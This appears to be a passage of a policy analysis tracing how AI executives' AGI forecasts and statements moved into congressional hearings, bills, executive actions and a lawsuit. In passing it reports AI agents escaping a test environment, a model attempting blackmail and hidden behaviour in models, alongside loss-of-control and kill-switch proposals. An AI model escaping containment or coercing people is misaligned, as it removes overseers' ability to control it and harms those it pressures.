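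The testimony linked the forecast to the request with a claim about scaling. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. If one step up takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times. That would be a poor investment unless each gain were worth far more than the last. Altman asserted that it was, calling the social value of steadily rising intelligence "super-exponential in nature". The argument explains why OpenAI wanted so many chips and power stations, but not why AGI should arrive by 2029. The only support the testimony gave for that date was how fast the field had advanced since 2016.

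The senators never discussed when AGI might arrive. Altman set aside his prepared text and told a story about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis. *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025), a record of the hearing, shows that neither he nor any senator used the term AGI. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, came closest when he asked about the singularity. Altman replied that AI felt like the start of a new era of human history and called for humility and some caution, but he gave no date.

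The senators also missed the obvious question of how Brad Smith's stated goal for AI fit with OpenAI's. Smith, Microsoft's president, asked rhetorically whether the industry was trying to build machines that would outperform people in all their jobs or machines that would help people get better ones, and said it "indisputably" needed to be the second. Altman was on the same panel, and his company's charter defines AGI as something close to the first.

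Most of the senators wanted to know what the companies needed. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked each witness to say in five words what the government should do to win the race, and Dan Sullivan of Alaska later asked much the same. Sullivan also recommended Alaska for data centers, citing its gas, land, water and cold weather. John Curtis asked what would make Utah attractive to such projects, and Eric Schmitt asked for more investment in St. Louis. A senator who hopes a company will build in his state has some reason not to press its chief executive on his forecasts.

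Altman took a different line on regulation than he had in 2023. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI like Europe's, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". When Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set AI standards, the other three witnesses said yes and Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted one light federal framework instead of fifty sets of state rules, and "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

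Altman still supported some regulation. He told Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made a lot of sense and told Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough. But he added that, having "learned more about how the world works", he was more afraid of policy going too far. Cruz's wording made one answer much easier than the other, since few witnesses would defend a heavy-handed process. Fortune (2025) recalled Altman's earlier licensing proposal but acknowledged that the new hearing was all about geopolitical competition.

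The license Altman proposed in 2023 would have been a form of prior approval, and he didn't explain what was wrong with it. One can argue that a short timeline makes delay riskier, because China might get to AGI first, but it also means that the dangerous models the license was meant to control would arrive sooner. Altman's change of policy seems to depend less on when he expected AGI than on which danger he was asked about, which was the models themselves in 2023 and a Chinese lead in 2025.

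### The China committee hears a date

At a 100-minute hearing on June 25, 2025, Jack Clark told the House Select Committee on the CCP several times when he expected powerful AI. According to the committee's transcript, he said in his opening statement that it "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". He told Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, that extremely powerful systems "are going to be built in the coming 18 months or so", and he told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, "single-digit years". In his answer to Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, near the end, the forecast had become "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

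"Could be buildable" is a claim that something is technically possible, while "are going to be built" and "arrives" are predictions that it will happen. Clark may not have meant to make a stronger claim, since a witness answering live questions will not repeat a careful sentence word for word. But a staff member summarizing the testimony could have used any of these versions.

Fourteen of the sixteen members listed as present spoke. The table sorts them by how they responded to the claim that very powerful AI was close. "Accepted" means the member spoke of such AI as close in their own words or used the claim as a reason to act. "Redirected to China" means the member turned mainly to competition with China without addressing the timing. "Questioned" would mean the member asked whether the forecast was right or what it was based on, and "ignored" means the member mostly pursued another subject.

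| Member | What the member did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (R), chair | Asked about chip tracking, export controls and attracting foreign talent | Redirected to China |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D) | Asked about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, Nvidia's chips and Anthropic's safety tests | Redirected to China |
| André Carson (D) | Asked about propaganda and deepfakes | Ignored |
| Darin LaHood (R) | Asked about a moratorium on state AI laws, got the forecast in reply and thanked Clark | Ignored |
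| Neal Dunn (R) | Asked about an AI that attempted blackmail, then about hidden behavior in Chinese models | Redirected to China |
| Seth Moulton (D) | Hoped that Clark's short timeline would inform votes that week | Accepted |
| Dusty Johnson (R) | Called for urgency and asked whether safety work could lose the race | Redirected to China |
| Ritchie Torres (D) | Described a race with China to superintelligence and asked about energy | Redirected to China |
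| Ashley Hinson (R) | Asked about Chinese copying and about conflicts of interest at Anthropic | Redirected to China |
| Shontel Brown (D) | Asked how to prepare workers | Ignored |
| Zach Nunn (R) | Called AI the Manhattan Project of this generation and asked about Chinese attacks | Redirected to China |
| Jill Tokuda (D) | Called superintelligence a threat "we face right now", with AGI as its precursor | Accepted |
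| Nathaniel Moran (R) | Said that AI would soon be able to do its own research and development | Accepted |
| Ro Khanna (D) | Asked when safety tests should be ready, got the date and moved on to jobs | Ignored |

Three members accepted the claim, seven redirected it, four ignored it and none questioned it. The boundaries between these categories are debatable. Torres spoke of superintelligence as something one country would reach first, and Krishnamoorthi was drafting a bill about AGI, though neither said it was close. Dunn asked what mistakes Congress might make "in the AGI world". If treating AGI or superintelligence as a real prospect counted as accepting the claim, the number who accepted it would rise from three to six. Nobody questioned it on any reading of the transcript, because no member asked Clark how he had arrived at his date, how sure he was, or how they would know if he was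 wrong.

A few members came close to questioning Clark's timeline. Hinson asked how Anthropic managed possible conflicts of interest, mentioning staff who had worked for the Biden administration. Nunn said the US needed to be "clear-eyed about what our expectations are for AI", but he didn't apply this to Clark. Johnson doubted Clark's policy rather than his timeline. He pressed Clark on whether safety would slow the US down, and when Clark said he saw no tradeoff so far, Johnson replied, "I want to believe you are right."

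Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, had given the committee a different view in his opening statement, saying that it was "difficult, if not impossible, to predict how it will develop". Clark then gave a date to within a few months. No member asked the two men to settle the difference. Each member had about five minutes, and several had come with posters, bills to promote or questions about their own districts. The committee also exists to study competition with the Chinese Communist Party, so members unsurprisingly turned to China most often. The lack of questions is better evidence of how hearings work than of how many members believed Clark.

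The clearest use of the forecast in the hearing came in Clark's exchange with Moulton. Congress was debating whether to temporarily stop states from regulating AI. Clark had told LaHood that there "must be a Federal solution", and that without one, an accident or misuse could lead to extreme overregulation that would damage the industry. He told Moulton that the timeline was so short that Congress should keep state action as an option in case no federal framework came. Moulton had argued for state experiments before Clark answered, so the forecast gave him a new argument for a position he already held.

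Clark had a short timeline but wanted only some measures soon. He asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027 and for agreed national security tests within a year. When Khanna asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require third-party verification, Clark called this "too early" and wanted agreed tests first. When Tokuda asked whether companies like his should invest directly in the infrastructure they rely on, he said that Anthropic worked with local communities. He added that if powerful systems were built "in several years", it would make sense to look at their social effects afresh, and that this was a conversation to be ready for in three or four years.

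Together, Clark's answers made the help that Anthropic wanted from government seem more urgent than the main obligations that members suggested for it. Each answer is defensible on its own, because nobody can verify compliance with a test that doesn't exist, and the social effects of powerful AI could lag well behind its arrival. Clark also offered to have AI companies, including Anthropic, share more data on how their systems affect jobs, which would burden them.

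### Krishnamoorthi's bill

The main AI company statement Krishnamoorthi used was the remark on his poster about building a bunker before releasing AGI. It suggests that someone at OpenAI thought AGI would be dangerous, but it included no date and does not suggest that AGI was near. Krishnamoorthi used it to argue that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released "until we know it is safe", and then announced the AGI Safety Act.

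As he described it, the act would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He called this common sense, but both requirements would be hard to enforce. Regulators would have to decide which systems count as AGI and test whether they are aligned with human values, though companies disagree about what AGI is and people disagree about values. Many laws that apply to people depend on intent or on punishments such as prison, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to comply with them. A requirement on the developer would be easier to apply.

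He said only that he was "working on" the bill, so the announcement does not show that he introduced it. That same morning, he and Moolenaar introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, to stop federal agencies from using Chinese and Russian models. That bill had the chair's support and dealt with products that already existed. The contrast fits the rest of the hearing, where members found it much easier to act on China than on AGI.

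Moran, the Texas Republican who expected AI to do its own research soon, has since acted on a related worry about controlling AI. In July 2026 he and Rep. Ted Lieu introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. That incident probably did more to prompt the bill than anything Clark had said thirteen months earlier, but Moran was already concerned about control. At the 2025 hearing he had said that AI might solve problems in ways "that we can't control", and had asked the witnesses for a red line that China must not cross.

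### Company claims from other witnesses

At the China committee's hearing, Mark Beall, who represented an outside group, borrowed Anthropic's image for powerful AI, the "country full of geniuses in a data center". Clark, whom Beall called "my friend Jack", had used it less than an hour earlier. In his argument about nuclear stability, Beall imagined the geniuses inventing new missiles.

Beall was more careful about dates, introducing the "San Francisco consensus" by saying that "we don't know" when AGI might arrive. He then asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and for a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. Neither proposal requires the consensus to be right. But "consensus" overstates the support for a view held in one city, largely by people who build AI or invest in it, and no member asked who held it.

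Beall also used the companies' ambitions as an argument against them. When Khanna asked him about jobs, he said that many AI companies publicly aim to have AI "replace all humans at all jobs". He worried that people could become unemployable as well as unemployed, and he distrusted the industry's talk of a universal basic income. An executive could present the same prediction about jobs to investors as a reason to buy shares.

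Members sometimes change company claims when they relay them. Tokuda told Clark that Amodei had suggested a "token tax", which would give the government a small percentage of the revenue from language models to offset economic disruption. She then cited a possible "loss of 10 to 20 percent of white-collar jobs" and credited Brown with raising it. Brown had asked about workers but had given no such figure. The figure also differs from Amodei's warning a month earlier, which concerned half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

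Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, testified with William Saunders in September 2024. In May 2025, as a witness from CSET, she quoted forecasts by Amodei, Altman and Hassabis to a House judiciary panel. Toner had no product to sell, but the forecasts she quoted were not independent. The three executives run competing companies that draw on the same research and hire from the same small group of people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate estimates would be.

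Saunders said that AGI might be as little as three years away. This was his own judgment, which makes it harder to dismiss as marketing, but he formed it partly while working at OpenAI, so it isn't fully independent of the company's thinking.

### What senators repeated, and when

The September 2024 hearing was the last of six that Blumenthal's subcommittee held on the oversight of AI, starting with Altman's in May 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six to find out how much the technology industry shaped the senators' understanding of AI. The hearings covered general rules, journalism, election deepfakes and the insiders' accounts, and included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses.

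Leach used thematic analysis, a method in which a researcher labels passages of text by what they express and groups the labels into themes. She first classified each witness by the interest they represented. She then labeled statements in the testimony, most of them about three lines long, and wrote memos on the speakers' shared understandings of AI. She found that industry witnesses often invoked three of these understandings and that senators took them up. The first is that AI has tremendous potential benefits. The second is that its development is inevitable, so trying to stop it is pointless. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building AI that promotes American values and must stay ahead of China.

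Her most interesting finding for the study of forecasts is that senators tend to drop the industry's hedges. Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped to build tools that could one day help with climate change and curing cancer, and added, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer, which Altman had presented as a hope, among AI's "enormously productive uses". If senators treat hedges about dates the same way, they would soon turn "could be buildable by late 2026" into "will be here in 2026".

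The order of events weakens some of Leach's other examples. She quotes Durbin on AI's "enormous" potential, but he said this in his opening remarks in May 2023, before any witness had spoken, and he hedged, saying that drug companies "could" use AI to find new treatments. Blumenthal too had mentioned the promise of curing cancer before Altman began. To illustrate inevitability, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. The senators may still have picked up these ideas from the industry through the press or earlier meetings, but not from the testimony that Leach sets beside their words.

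Academics made some of the boldest claims. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the letter asking for a pause, testified alongside Amodei at the second hearing. Blumenthal said at that hearing that he didn't think a pause was "going to happen" and compared the state of AI to a gold rush. Leach also quotes Blumenthal's belief that superhuman AI might be only "a couple of years away". It is hard to tell whether Russell, Bengio or Amodei had persuaded him, if any of them had.

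Leach writes in her abstract that participants "overwhelmingly" represent the technology industry. Her appendix lists eight of the 21 witnesses as industry only and several others as academics with industry ties or as former employees. Elsewhere she gives the industry's share as ten of sixteen, which doesn't match the appendix. She reports no second coder to check her labels, and she doesn't count how often each theme appears, so readers can't tell whether her examples are typical. She also assumes that AI models only copy and never learn, so she treats most claims about future abilities as hype. Her study is good evidence that senators and companies talked about AI in similar terms, but it has little on when AGI might arrive and can't separate the industry's influence from ideas that were already common.

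### What happens outside the hearing room

Much of the contact between companies and Congress is private, and the public learns about it mainly when a member mentions it. For example, while questioning Clark, Krishnamoorthi asked whether Claude could guess what someone had left out of their diary, and said "you told us in a previous meeting" about trying this with entries written after the birth of Clark's child. The exchange shows that they had met and that Krishnamoorthi remembered a story about what Claude could do, but not whether Clark also talked about timelines. Dunn greeted Clark with "good to see you again", which shows only that they had met before.

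At the 2025 Senate hearing, several senators mentioned earlier conversations with Altman. Jacky Rosen of Nevada thanked him for spending time with her the day before, and Ted Budd of North Carolina recalled discussing DeepSeek with him a month or two earlier. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said Altman had visited his office the previous year and told him that upwards of 70% of jobs could be "limited" by AI. The word may be a transcription error for "eliminated".

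Peters's remark shows that a senator remembered a company leader's striking private claim for months and used it to frame a public question. It doesn't show that Altman created Peters's interest in the subject, since Peters told the same hearing that two of his bills on training people in AI had become law in 2022, well before the meeting. Altman neither confirmed nor disputed the figure. He said that the speed of change set AI apart from earlier technologies and that he didn't think anyone knew exactly how fast it would go. In his written testimony for the hearing, he was confident of AGI within four years.

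Altman's public and private statements may not have differed much, but this is the only point in the hearing where anyone could compare them. If he had told Peters that 70% of jobs were at risk, the senators at the 2025 hearing might have expected him to repeat it, but his written testimony described AI agents as "super assistants" for workers and did not warn of mass job losses. Peters may have misremembered, or Altman could have been describing a distant possibility.

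A five-minute exchange at a hearing can lead to private meetings and months of contact between staff, just as private meetings can lead to hearings. When Moran asked how to get more power onto the grid, Clark gave a short answer and offered a "more detailed private conversation". Clark also told Tokuda he would be eager to follow up on the social effects of AI. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, asked Altman to have OpenAI's employees work with his staff on protecting children, and Altman agreed.

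Amodei met members of the Senate Banking Committee in early 2026, and the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable in April. A roundtable is less formal than a hearing and need not produce a published transcript, so there may be no evidence of an AGI timeline given there unless a participant repeats it afterwards.

Outsiders have few ways to fill the gap. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress, so journalists can't use it to demand a senator's notes. Lobbying disclosures list the issues a company raised but not the arguments it made. Participants can describe a meeting to reporters, though each has an interest in how it sounds. The best remaining method is to look for details that had no public source at the time, such as Clark's diary or Altman's 70%. This works well for anecdotes and unusual numbers but badly for AGI timelines, because the executives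 had already given the same dates in public. A senator who says "2027" could have heard it in a private meeting or read it in the newspaper.

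## Company statements in bills, laws and official language

A quotation in a bill is better evidence of what a legislator wanted on the record than one in a hearing, because staff can spend weeks on a bill's wording, while a member has about five minutes to question a witness. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced two bills in 2026 and quoted AI executives to argue for both. Hardly any of what he quoted concerns when AGI will arrive.

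### The findings in the data center bill

Sanders introduced the first bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026, and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. A House version, H.R. 9442, followed in June. The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions.

The findings clause of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has two parts, one listing warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders" and the other listing calls for regulation and "reasonable pauses". Together they contain eighteen statements, counting two separate claims by one person as two. They also describe Jeff Bezos's plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots and Mark Zuckerberg's plan for a data center the size of Manhattan. The table sorts the eighteen statements.

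| Kind | Leaders of AI companies | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts (4) | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs in 1 to 5 years. Suleyman: most white-collar work automated in 12 to 18 months | Bill Gates: people not needed for most things, over the next decade. Jim Farley of Ford: half of US white-collar jobs gone within a decade |
| Undated warnings and predictions (6) | Musk: AI and robots will replace all jobs; AI is like "summoning the demon". Amodei: humanity may lack the maturity for the power it is about to get. Hassabis: ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution | Larry Ellison of Oracle: constant surveillance. Geoffrey Hinton: a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes us out |
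| Calls for restraint (8) | Musk: regulatory oversight (2018); would slow AI down if he could (2025). Hassabis and Amodei: would back a slowdown if others joined (2026). Altman: coordination among developers; a global regulatory framework (2023) | The 2023 open letter: a six-month pause. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others: a prohibition on superintelligence |

None of the eighteen statements in this clause mentions AGI. "Superintelligence" appears twice, both times without a date, in Altman's call for coordination and in the call for a prohibition. The four forecasts that give dates are all about work, and only two come from people who run AI companies. Someone who read only this clause would learn that many office workers might lose their jobs by 2031, but not that any company expected AGI.

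On February 25 Sanders gave a Senate speech, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), that included the lines from Musk, Gates, Suleyman and Hassabis that he later put in the bill. It also included two statements about AGI that he left out of the bill a month later. One was Amodei's forecast that we were only "a few years" from AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything". The other was the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which Sanders read out twice, though he presented it as the company's mission and never used the term AGI. In the speech he omitted a condition from Amodei's forecast. The original, which Axios quoted in January, depended on exponential progress continuing.

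Sanders's speech may explain why the jobs forecasts made it into the bill. After reading out OpenAI's definition, he asked what would happen to "the workers who have lost their jobs". He was treating AGI as a prediction about employment, and Suleyman and Amodei had predicted job losses more directly. He also multiplied Hassabis's two factors of ten to tell the Senate that AI would have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, but that figure was left out of the bill too.

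Sanders quotes most of these people as opponents. The clause gives the net worth of five of them, about $1.6 trillion in all. His office updated the details, changing Bezos from the fifth-richest person in the world in the February speech to the fourth-richest in the March bill. In the speech, Sanders said the billionaires were investing in AI to increase their wealth and power. He asked whether industry leaders might be exaggerating, answered "Perhaps", and said people should listen carefully to them anyway, which let him use Suleyman's forecast without being sure of it.

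The second part of the clause begins with the claim that the people who run the major AI companies want regulation and pauses in development, which overstates what the executives had asked for. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, and Amodei said he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did. Altman asked for coordination and regulation. Of the eight statements, only the open letter, which Musk signed, and the call for a prohibition are outright requests for a halt. Both the bill and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) include the conditions, so a careful reader can see that the introduction is overstated.

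Sanders's moratorium would start as soon as the bill became law, whatever China did. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. The export ban could slow other countries down, but it isn't the mutual slowdown that Hassabis and Amodei described.

The rest of the bill doesn't depend on any forecast, and its duties would be the same if Suleyman's 12-to-18-month prediction proved wrong. The bill covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as other large sites with high-powered or liquid-cooled servers. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, act to prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public. It would also have to protect electricity bills and the climate, and let affected communities reject a data center. The energy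 secretary would report every quarter on eleven subjects, including water use, noise and wages, but not on what the models can do.

### One forecast from interview to bill

Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs best shows how a statement changes on its way to Congress. Axios published it on May 28, 2025, after interviewing him. Morris (2025) covered the interview for Fortune the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI set to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years* (2025) followed the next day. Amodei repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2026 and in *The Adolescence of Technology*, and Fortune (2026) reported both.

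| Date | Where | What happens to half of these jobs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2025 | Axios | AI "could wipe out" | Next one to five years |
| May 28, 2025 | Morris | AI "could wipe out" | Within five years |
| May 29, 2025 | SiliconANGLE headline | AI "set to eliminate" | Within five years |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei's essay, as Axios quoted it | AI "will disrupt" | Over 1 to 5 years |
| Jan 27, 2026 | Fortune | "Will be eliminated" | Within one to five years |
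| Mar 25, 2026 | S. 4214 | AI "could displace" | Next 1 to 5 years |

Axios paraphrased Amodei, so even the first version may not use his exact words. Within hours, "one to five years" had become "within five years". The two are consistent, but a reader of the second would not know that Amodei thought the losses might come as early as 2026. SiliconANGLE's headline turned a possibility into an expectation, although the article below it was more cautious than Axios: AI "could eliminate up to half" of the jobs.

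In January Amodei wrote "disrupt", but Fortune's account went back to "eliminated". The change of verb also matters, because a disrupted job may still exist, with different tasks and perhaps lower pay.

Axios attached a second number to the forecast, an unemployment rate of 10 to 20%. This probably explains why Representative Jill Tokuda spoke of losing 10 to 20% of white-collar jobs at the China committee's hearing four weeks later. Amodei's range covered the whole labor force, and someone seems to have applied it to white-collar workers by mistake. Her version was much milder than his forecast for young office workers, even though she was taking the threat seriously.

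The bill is closer to Amodei's own words than the headlines were. Its wording comes from a passage in his January essay where he recalled predicting in 2025 that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in the next one to five years. Sanders's office kept the word "could", unlike the senators in Leach's study who dropped Altman's hedges. The bill's other quotation from Amodei, about "almost unimaginable power", comes from the same essay, as do both of the Amodei lines in Sanders's February speech. Sanders's office therefore probably worked from the essay, or from long extracts, rather than from news reports of the 2025 interview.

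Taking the sentence out of the essay changed the dates it referred to. Amodei was describing a prediction he had made in May 2025, so his "next" one to five years ended between May 2026 and May 2030. In a bill introduced in March 2026, the same words seem to refer to a period ending between March 2027 and March 2031. The drafters copied the words accurately, but the forecast moved ten months later, and it will move again whenever someone repeats it without the original date.

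The bill's quotation also leaves out the AGI forecast that Amodei's jobs forecast depends on. In the essay, he wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be only one or two years away. Fortune explained that he expected only half of entry-level knowledge jobs to disappear because such AI would take time to spread through society. Someone who thinks AGI is decades away might accept the jobs forecast without noticing that it depends on AGI arriving much sooner.

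By the time the House version appeared, Amodei had begun to describe AI's effect on jobs differently, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in May in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. In July Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast could still come true by 2030, and losses among new graduates could be large without moving the national rate much. But the bill's version no longer reflects what Anthropic thinks, and it will stay in the pending bill's findings unless someone amends them.

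### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders announced his second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026, with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They published the text on September 23. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

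The sponsors' definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, released with the announcement, Sanders and Casar applied the term to any system with capabilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to have them. The word "match" extends the definition to AGI, because a system exactly as good as people would count as superintelligence. "A broad range" is also less demanding than "most", so the definition arguably covered models that were already on sale. Their press release from the same day described the banned systems more narrowly, as ones that "surpass human intelligence".

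The bill text uses a narrower definition, under which a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). An AI that only equaled people would no longer qualify on that ground. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however it compares with people on ordinary tasks.

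Even the narrower definition is close to what some companies call AGI. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI, would probably also outperform them in most cognitive domains, so the bill would probably ban the product that OpenAI exists to build. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, and Greg Brockman told reporters that it might be AGI. Under a law like this one, he would have had good reason not to say so, because the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Its staff would presumably test a model before deciding, but a statement by the company's president that AGI had arrived could count against the company.

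The temporary pause has a clearer limit, since it applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. In his February speech, Sanders said that training the most advanced models would soon take 10^27 operations, a hundred times that limit. A regulator could enforce the pause by examining a company's computing records, without having to judge whether a model was as clever as a person.

Other bills handle the problem of definition differently. S. 2938, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, sets its threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Its definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to an unofficial summary by CongressDocket. Autonomy would be easier to observe than intelligence, though a very capable system that only answered questions might escape the definition.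 The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists key terms such as "frontier model", "large frontier developer" and "catastrophic risk", but not AGI. A law that used those terms could apply to a dangerous model whether or not anyone thought it was generally intelligent.

It is less clear how the Sanders bill would treat systems on the way to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan, however, described self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Banning systems with these characteristics is very different from watching for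 warning signs, because current models can already deceive people, and a ban on every system with that capacity would take effect long before superintelligence.

Sanders used executives' words differently in September than he had in March. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on admissions and promises and includes no forecasts about AGI or jobs. Sanders said that the companies' leaders openly admit to losing control of a technology they only partly understand. The release also described the July escape of OpenAI's agents and reported that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged similar failures.

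The promises came from the companies' own safety policies, which said that if the technology got ahead of the safeguards, Meta would "stop development", OpenAI would "halt further development" and Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment. The sponsors wrote that their bill "holds these frontier labs to their words". This is a stronger way to use a company's statement than quoting a forecast, which may be wrong or exaggerated to impress investors. An admission that a system escaped concerns a past event and is embarrassing to the company, so the company had less reason to invent it.

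The argument still has gaps. Each company had promised to stop if it judged its own safeguards inadequate, and Sanders wants Congress to make that judgment for all of them. The release claims that none of the companies had taken "meaningful steps" to back up their promises, but OpenAI had slowed Astra's release for extra safety testing. Sanders might reply that this was a delay rather than a halt. When he presented the text on September 23, he made the point conditional, saying it would be irresponsible to let the companies go further if their leaders admit that "they are losing control".

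If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, the case for permanently banning it is also much the same whether it is two years away or twenty, although the date affects how quickly Congress should act. Sanders and Casar both based their urgency on that summer's incidents, and Casar also based his on the four years since the first version of ChatGPT. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the announcement as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive AI policy, even if the bill made no progress.

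Some people inside the companies support the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI who thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", and a Google DeepMind engineer who considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome on the current path. The engineer said he was not speaking for his employer. Their statements are about danger, like those of most of the executives Sanders has quoted, and neither gives a date.

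The bill's critics argued about its costs and methods, not about whether superintelligence was near. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, said in a statement that banning advances in AI would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific research and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he wanted a more measured approach. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

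### What became law or policy

Congress included AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law enacted in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee must develop policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. It must also study how the technology is likely to develop over several time horizons and report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

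Nothing in the section ties it to a company forecast, since it names no company, quotes no executive and gives no date by which AGI might arrive. Congress was asking the department to make its own forecast. The companies' predictions may have helped to make AGI seem worth studying, but a defense act contains hundreds of provisions and seldom records where they came from. The section also costs the companies nothing and restricts nobody, so members could vote for it whatever they thought of AGI timelines.

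The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to have multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Those companies would have gained a great deal from the program, but the commission didn't attribute the idea to them in the recommendation. It justified the program by citing competition with China.

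The recommendation also sets no date for AGI, and its definition is inconsistent. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, then says they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system as good as most people would meet only the first part, because the second describes superintelligence. A program director would need to know which of the two Congress intended to fund.

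On September 29, Donald Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch's vocabulary. A week earlier, he had told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call. He may well have got the word from AI companies, which had made it familiar, and Meta had named a laboratory after it. But the reason he gave was how the old name sounds, not when anyone expects superintelligence to arrive. The day after the speech, Sanders and Casar published their bill, which would make superintelligence a crime.

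On the day of the order, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with minimum standards for internal controls due a month later. The companies had a say in this policy, since they had to agree to it. But the deadlines are calendar dates that apply whether or not AGI is close, and they do not tie the accord to a company forecast.

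Executives' statements are also being used in court. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Like the Sanders bills, the suit uses those warnings against the people who made them. A court tests such statements more thoroughly than Congress does. The companies can dispute what an executive meant, and if the case gets far enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents that might show whether the company believed the warnings.

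### Why a sponsor quotes an executive

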